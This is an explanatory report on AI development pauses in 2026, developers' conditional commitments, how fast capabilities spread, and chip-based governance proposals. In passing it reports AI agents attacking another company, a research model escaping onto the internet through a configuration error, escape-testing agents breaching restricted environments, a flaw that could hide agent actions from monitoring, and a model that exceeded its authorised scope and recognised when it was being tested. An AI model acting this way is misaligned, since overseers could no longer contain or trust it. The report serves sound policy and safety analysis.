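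| Who and when | What stopped | Stated reason | How long | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | Rapid development | They asked for at least six months | No leading developer stopped |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | An attack by its agents on another company, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some work in the same month |
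| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its riskier training environments | To improve alignment and security | Several weeks | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | No matching halt reported |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Open-ended | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
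| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next frontier model | To protect the weights from theft and improve alignment | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI proposed a ceiling on AI ability |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for good answers or actions. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber skill in OpenAI's safety rules. It also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

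OpenAI then isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended automated monitoring to more of its models' activity. When an alert indicates that an activity may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

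Despite these precautions, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get onto the internet. During the training halt that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web's software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training, but did not announce this until 23 October.

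Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's November delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another.

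Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before it uses any new model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. When AI systems do much of that building, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

A critic of Anthropic, writing in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The critic accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9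 November, so customers kept getting better models.

Google did not slow its releases to match Anthropic's delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans. Google had presumably trained them before Anthropic announced the delay, so their release is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival's halt. Judging that would require knowing whether Google changed the size or timing of its later training runs.

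### Promises with exits

Before 2026, companies had mostly promised to stop under stated conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes such promises as commitments that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place. A company doesn't have to choose a stopping date years in advance, because whether it stops depends on test results. Such a promise can reduce risk without slowing development unnecessarily, and it requires little of the company until a model fails the test.

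Competition makes these promises harder to keep. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger protection. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

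OpenAI's clause makes some sense in a stag hunt. A developer that restrains itself while its rival continues gets a payoff of 1, and it can get back to 2 by relaxing its rules. This option makes it safer to begin restraint, and a rival that values mutual restraint has a reason not to trigger the clause. But with several rivals, the least careful one may be enough to trigger it. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a high standard, the chance that all five do is 59%.

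Anthropic's condition reflects the delay calculation, in which a company without a lead can't delay the frontier by stopping alone. But if every company reasons this way, only the leader ever has a duty to stop, and in a close race nobody does. In June Anthropic made a different pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, which the Tech Trenches critic called a promise that "never has to be kept". Companies that all make this pledge start out racing and continue until everyone agrees to stop. If they made the similar-sounding promise to hold back until someone defects, they would start with restraint. Both racing and restraint can be stable in a stag hunt, so the industry could stay in whichever one it starts with.

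Anthropic later showed more restraint than these conditions required. It postponed its next training run in November without making the delay depend on its rivals, although Amodei described American companies as only months apart. The exits and promises a company puts in writing therefore do not prove what it will do.

### Calls for a common brake

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a statement with a more modest request than the 2023 letter. They said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The newsletter writer thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow development later rather than calling for a slowdown now.

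OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that it had more than 1,300 signatures, from every American frontier company. They read it as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. Many people could sign without agreeing on how soon anyone should use that option. This helps explain the support, but it also makes the letter weak evidence that the signatories would accept a halt.

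In September, Amodei went further and called for progress to slow immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes three steps in his plan: independent reviewers inside the companies, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. It also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for market dominance as they prepared to sell shares to the public, a time when commercial rivals rarely hold back.

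In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and significantly more capable model to help develop its successors, a measure Anthropic was trying voluntarily. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risks unacceptable. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a movable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate protections against the risks of each level before moving up to it.

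OpenAI wanted common standards because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. It suggested measuring a model's level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. UA.News reports that OpenAI did not say what the government should do to a company that broke the rules.

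Competition law is an obstacle to such standards. If rivals agree among themselves to release fewer products or improve them more slowly, the authorities may treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that required all of them to slow down would avoid the problem. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is public.

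The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to be clearer about what he would accept. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible because authoritarian states might get ahead, he seems to be rejecting a pause by America or Anthropic alone. He could still support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. In that case his main objection would be that others would carry on, and an agreement with China could remove it. He could also reject even that pause, mainly because he values the benefits of AI and thinks it can be built safely.

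### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins", which treats the race as a contest for a single prize. Someone who believes this sees almost no value in a rival's victory and has little interest in mutual restraint, unless the danger is also very large.

Chinese criticism focused on who would set the rules. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants an eventual agreement with China, but he also wants strict limits on AI chip exports, and if democracies agreed on a slowdown first, they would write most of its terms before China was asked to join.

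In the two-developer game, both sides gain equally from stopping, but an actual freeze would leave China six to 12 months behind. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.2 to China, while continuing alone was still worth 2.5, China would continue and the United States would have no reason to stop. A better offer to China might include a share of the benefits, a say in the rules or permission to catch up, but these would make the deal less attractive to the United States. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, giving up part of its lead to make the offer believable.

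By late 2026 both governments were still refusing to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. This is good evidence that they would not agree then, but much weaker evidence that they never could, since political will may change if AI causes more harm. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will never cooperate can make the prediction come true, because each side then races in the expectation that the other will.

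### Stopping and staying stopped

The halts of 2026 show that companies in an intense race can stop. OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work twice in two months, though no law required it to and no competitor had agreed to do the same. It accepted what it called significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Anthropic then postponed a major training run shortly before selling shares to the public. These decisions count against the claim that it is always irrational for one company to stop alone because others would carry on the work.

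But these halts also served the companies' own interests. A company whose agents break into other people's systems may lose customers and face lawsuits, and stolen weights would give a competitor the product of a very expensive training run. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had less to gain from continuing alone, much as the stag hunt assumes. The halts are weaker evidence that a company would stop to prevent harm that fell mainly on others.

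The pauses were also short. The training halts lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and Anthropic's delay was planned to last at least six weeks. A company with a lead of a few months could stop for that long and still be ahead when it resumed. These pauses therefore don't show whether a company would stay stopped while a rival overtook it, which is the case the substitution premise is mainly about.

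The closest example is Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos. Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. The delay calculation would predict such a loss. By the end of June OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The delay gave defenders some months to find and repair flaws in their software, but Anthropic kept developing models during that time, so it gave up sales more than research.

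The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they reported in October. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

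A government can force a company to halt, as one did in June when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without such an order, a long halt depends on the company's willingness to lose money and influence, and on its investors' patience. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei described the delay, but investors may have been responding to the stock's addition to a major index, which obliges some funds to buy it. UA.News cites an estimate that a delay lasting beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January, whether or not its competitors have waited.

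## How capabilities become cheaper and spread

However long Anthropic waits, it will become cheaper each year for other developers to reproduce what its existing models can do. According to the generality argument's premise about diffusion, restrictions therefore weaken over time. They do, often quickly, but the speed depends on how people get the capability. The fastest legal way is available only if one of a few companies chooses to publish its model weights.

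### Ways an ability reaches more people

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as researchers find methods that need fewer operations (algorithmic progress) and as chipmakers sell more operations per dollar. For example, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), a model that correctly classified 93% of the pictures in a standard image recognition test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

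The two causes account for this fall fairly well. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, or fourfold over the period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed about every nine months, which is a reduction of about 40-fold over the same period. Together these give a fall of about 160-fold, compared with an actual fall of at least 200-fold.

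Published research gives new methods to everyone at once, but leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 and released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation mostly helps developers who are catching up, because someone has to build the teacher first.

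Finally, people can skip training by obtaining finished weights that the developer has published or somebody has stolen. Anthropic gave the risk of theft as one reason for its November delay.

### How fast training costs fall

Suppose that it takes C₀ of compute to train a model with a certain ability today, and that better methods cut the requirement g-fold each year. After t years the requirement is

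C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

and a fall by a factor of F takes ln F / ln g years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of g.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

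At the fastest rate, a group with a hundredth of a leading developer's compute could match the leader's current model in just over a year. Cheaper chips shorten the wait for a group with little money. If the price of computation also halves every two years, costs fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years at the slowest rate, instead of 4.2.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error in pre-training halves every 8.4 months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Carlsmith used much the same halving time to work out how long a halt could last. The
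 study fits an equation that relates a model's error to its number of weights N, its number of training tokens D, and the year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a method that halves both the N and the D needed for a given error cuts the compute to a quarter.

Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so it can't measure progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model of ability c scores σ(a(c − d)) on a benchmark of difficulty d, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. With this scale, one can compare the compute used to train equally able models from different years. Epoch AI lists the paper's main estimate as a sixfold fall each year in the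 compute needed for a given ability. Two alternative methods in the paper gave tenfold and twentyfold.

The highest figure is from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He expected a smaller decline the following year, of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

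### Why the estimates disagree

These studies partly measure different things. Much recent improvement has come from post-training, which the lowest estimate leaves out. Scher also separates progress at the frontier from catch-up, meaning how quickly followers repeat the leaders' achievements with less compute. Followers can use distillation, and they already know that the goal is achievable. The spread of dangerous abilities depends on the rate of catch-up, so the higher estimates matter more here if they are sound.

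These estimates rest on very little data, however. None of Scher's trend lines had more than eight models on it, and the rates for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A single model trained with more compute than necessary can distort such a line. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, the total improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed.

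A commenter on Scher's post argued that his result depended on two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year, which is much closer to Scher's view than to a threefold fall. Two other objections still stand. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and reasoning models use more compute during inference, which a count of training compute leaves out.

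Epoch AI's newsletter article gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author admits that his earlier work assumed all developers had equally good methods, and that dropping this assumption might make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) challenges this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most innovations work this way, small developers gain less from them than large ones and will catch up more slowly than the formula predicts.

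Progress might also slow if frontier training stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments of at most 10¹⁸, and models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A halt to frontier training would therefore probably slow diffusion without stopping it.

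### How far open-weight models trail

Very few people will ever train a large model. A single well-funded company can still give everyone an ability, years before they could afford to train a model that has it, by publishing its own model's weights for them to download. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a better guide than the decay formula to how soon an ability becomes widely available.

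Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it only for skill at attacking computers.

| Source | Abilities | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
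| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such simulations. It also warns that open-weight models may not match the unusually large jumps in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

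The figures show no clear trend. The general gap widened slightly, while AISI found that the gap in cyber skill had narrowed and Epoch AI later put it at 6 to 7 months. All of these figures may be too low, because *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers' own figures need particular care. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws, but Epoch AI's index, which combines several cyber tests, put it half a year behind.

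Even if the true lag in general ability is twice the measured one, it is under a year. The followers also use much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index less than six months later, with about a tenth of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

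Barnett points out that a few chips can run a frontier model that took tens of thousands or more to train. This is because training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while processing one token afterwards takes about 2N. Training on ten trillion tokens takes about as much computation as processing 30 trillion. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack, so the same amount of computation would cover about 300,000 attempts.

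Developers use thousands of chips to train a model within months, but running it requires only enough chips to hold its weights in memory. The weights of the largest open models are about one terabyte, so five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. Smaller models need less memory, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Running thousands of copies at once still requires a large data centre, which limits what a small group can do with stolen or downloaded weights.

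Running costs are falling too. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These are advertised prices, which reflect profit margins and competition as well as efficiency. V4-Pro also did worse than the older Claude model in the long simulated attack, so the low price buys less on harder work. *Price of Progress*, a study cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to isolate efficiency by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It estimated an improvement of about threefold a year.

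### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the kind of control that let Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. Users who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times.

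A government could order websites to delete a released model's weights, which would deter casual users, but it could not find every copy already downloaded. Barnett argues that even the developer of an unreleased model would struggle to prove it had deleted the weights, because training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. If only a limited group had received the weights, the government might prevent further spread but could hardly confirm that it had succeeded.

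Releasing a model's weights also has benefits. Hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. That permanence is part of what these users want, but it also makes release dangerous. Developers could keep most of the benefits by removing dangerous abilities before release, to the extent that they are able to.

### Leaders find new abilities first

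Pilz and colleagues accept that abilities spread but point out that the improvements that spread them also help the leaders. They distinguish the access effect, by which a given level of performance becomes cheaper, from the performance effect, by which a given budget buys better performance. If models gain an ability once they are good enough, the developer with the largest budget gets there first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last, by which time the leader is far ahead. Leaders have also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

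A government that wants early warning of a dangerous ability therefore has only a few leading companies to watch. Defenders can also use those companies' models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. These are good arguments against the claim that the spread of abilities makes oversight pointless, but they assume that the companies recognise a new ability before they release the model.

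But a leader's growing budget doesn't delay when a small group reaches X, because that depends on g and on the group's own budget. Whether the leader's advantage protects anyone depends on the harm. An attacker's model is useless if it finds only flaws that a better model has already helped to repair. Starting an epidemic, however, depends on an absolute level of ability. The attacker needs only a model good enough to help make the pathogen, even if the government has a better one. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

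A lead also matters less where there is little left to improve. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so followers have largely caught up. The leaders will not always be the first to develop dangerous abilities, because some may need only a small, specialised model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

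### What a delay can buy

A six-month restriction prevents the harm that people would have done in those months, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. It does more good if defenders do, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

Under the decay formula, limiting attackers to a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have delays them by roughly two years if g is 3, but only seven months if g is 60. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year unless regulators lower it or restrict research.

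Z.ai normally publishes its models' weights, but it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights to finish safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber skill, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

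Preparation time is easy to waste. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

Security fixes that reach users late can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders would gain more from shortening that delay than from a few more months before the next open-weight model.

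Some defences take much longer to put in place than the current lag. A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may keep vulnerable equipment for years. If a pathogen has no vaccine or treatment, a temporary restriction only postpones the danger unless it lasts until someone develops one. That could take longer than a limit on training would remain effective if methods kept improving at roughly the estimated rates.

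Barnett takes this as a reason to act early. Better methods and published weights are almost impossible to take back, so he wants governments to be able to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it. He concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. His immediate proposals therefore don't include a halt. They begin with locating the world's AI chips while relatively few large data centres still hold most of the computing power.

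## Controlling the chips that training needs

Barnett starts with chips because people can't copy them. A new training method can reach every laboratory on the day somebody publishes it, and the weights of a frontier model fit on a hard drive. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips that only a few companies know how to make. This dependence on chips is the strongest objection to the generality argument, whose fifth premise is that no such input exists.

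### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Supporters of chip controls usually point to four properties of compute. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run takes up a lot of space and electricity. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, at a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. Suppliers can deny it to people, since a chip is an object that a seller can refuse to sell. Only a few companies supply the best chips. Finally, inspectors can measure it. If n chips each have a top speed of s operations a second, and spend a share u of that speed on useful work, then in t seconds they perform

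C = n × s × u × t

operations. Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. It does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when training software keeps it reasonably busy, so 100,000 of them would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in five months. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can therefore work out the largest training run it could have completed, without reading any of its code.

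### From mirrors to data centres

The software used to design AI chips comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Nvidia and AMD design chips to sell, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei design some for their own services.

The factory coats a wafer of very pure silicon with a light-sensitive material and projects a pattern onto it, then repeats this for layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint ran in English, reports that one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

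Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC also dominates the step that joins processor and memory, and no competitor does it at a comparable scale. The finished chips go into servers, and most of the servers go into large data centres.

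Some of these companies are much harder to replace than others. A chip factory that lost its gas supplier could turn to another, but nobody could replace ASML or TSMC for years. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States has been using this supply chain against China for several years, so there is evidence of how chip controls work in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI counts that attribute about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or 5 to 6%. Fithian says the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI. China has tried to build its own supply chain and can make the second-best type of lithography machine, but it still needs foreign components. Export controls are the most likely reason that a country with so much money and industry has so few of these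 chips.

The controls have been less successful at keeping China behind. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, partly because developers with fewer chips can learn from the leaders. China might have drawn level without the controls, so it is hard to say how much they achieved, but they have not produced a lead of many years.

Some chips are also smuggled past the controls, and Barnett worries that these may be missing from the sales and financial records that investigators would use to trace them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that the controls depend on reliable ways to confirm where chips are, who uses them and what for. It describes checks that could be in place within about a year, which suggests that the existing ones are inadequate.

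US export policy has also been inconsistent. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export rules, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China and then allowed it again (Phenomenal World, 2025). This inconsistency is a problem for any of the proposals below, but it is little evidence about whether a restriction could work. Export controls are also a harder test of chip restrictions than an agreement would be, because China has strong reasons to resist them.

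### Three designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit training directly. The "hardwired pause" that Fithian and others proposed in October 2026 would change which chips factories make. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote a week after the July letter from AI company employees, sets out four options for US regulation.

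| Design | Forbids | Still permits | Inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that makes general models more capable | Running existing models, small training runs, and medium ones with approval | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Frontier training, and making chips suited to it, for about ten years | Running approved models, and declared research at international sites | What factories make, and what the existing chips are doing |
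| Options for the United States, July 2026 | Depends on the option, from all improvement of frontier models to excessive risk | Selling access to existing models, and in most options some research | How companies divide their compute, which models they use for research, or how much risk they create |

### The draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wrote the treaty for governments that have come to believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and they expect it might have to last for decades.

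The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models may use at most 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

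These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limits below the compute used for frontier models because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities. They would update the register every 90 days. The threshold of 16 comes from the formula for C, since 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners could keep their chips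 and continue selling access to existing models.

Controlling these chips is delicate because TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The most controversial part is the ban on research. Without one, better methods would let smaller and smaller groups of chips train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues use the lowest estimate of progress in these methods, threefold a year, and note that the invention of the transformer equalled about two years of that progress. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Enforcement might be manageable if, as Scher and colleagues think, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary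 skills. The ban still looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a government could hide a few dozen mathematicians far more easily than a data centre, though the mathematicians would need chips to test their ideas at scale.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets. They say the political will for it doesn't exist, and propose starting with less demanding steps such as sharing information.

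### A pause built into the chips

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a hardwired pause, in which factories would stop making chips capable of frontier training and make "inference-only" chips instead. Governments would register the existing training chips, verify that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as the new ones arrived.

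The design works because training changes a model's weights and inference does not. A manufacturer can build the weights of one approved model into a chip's circuits, and the chip then runs that model very efficiently but can't be used to train another. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes along. A pause would solve that problem and give customers a commercial reason to buy the chips that keep the pause in place.

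Inspectors would eventually have much less to do than under the draft treaty, because they would check that a few factories produced only the permitted chips and would no longer need to judge what millions of flexible chips were doing. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in what Eichengreen and colleagues call internationally governed "scientific preserves".

The transition is the hard part, because the new chips would take time to design and produce. Until they were ready, the pause would depend on a thorough census of existing chips and on verification tools that Fithian says are still under development. He thinks imperfect tools might be enough at first, because anyone cheating would have to tie up more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

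The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who helped write the proposal, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of making it work.

### Rules for American companies

Verification is much easier if a government regulates only companies on its own territory. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow its developers "with essentially no further preparation". It offers four ways to do so and suggests starting with the simplest:

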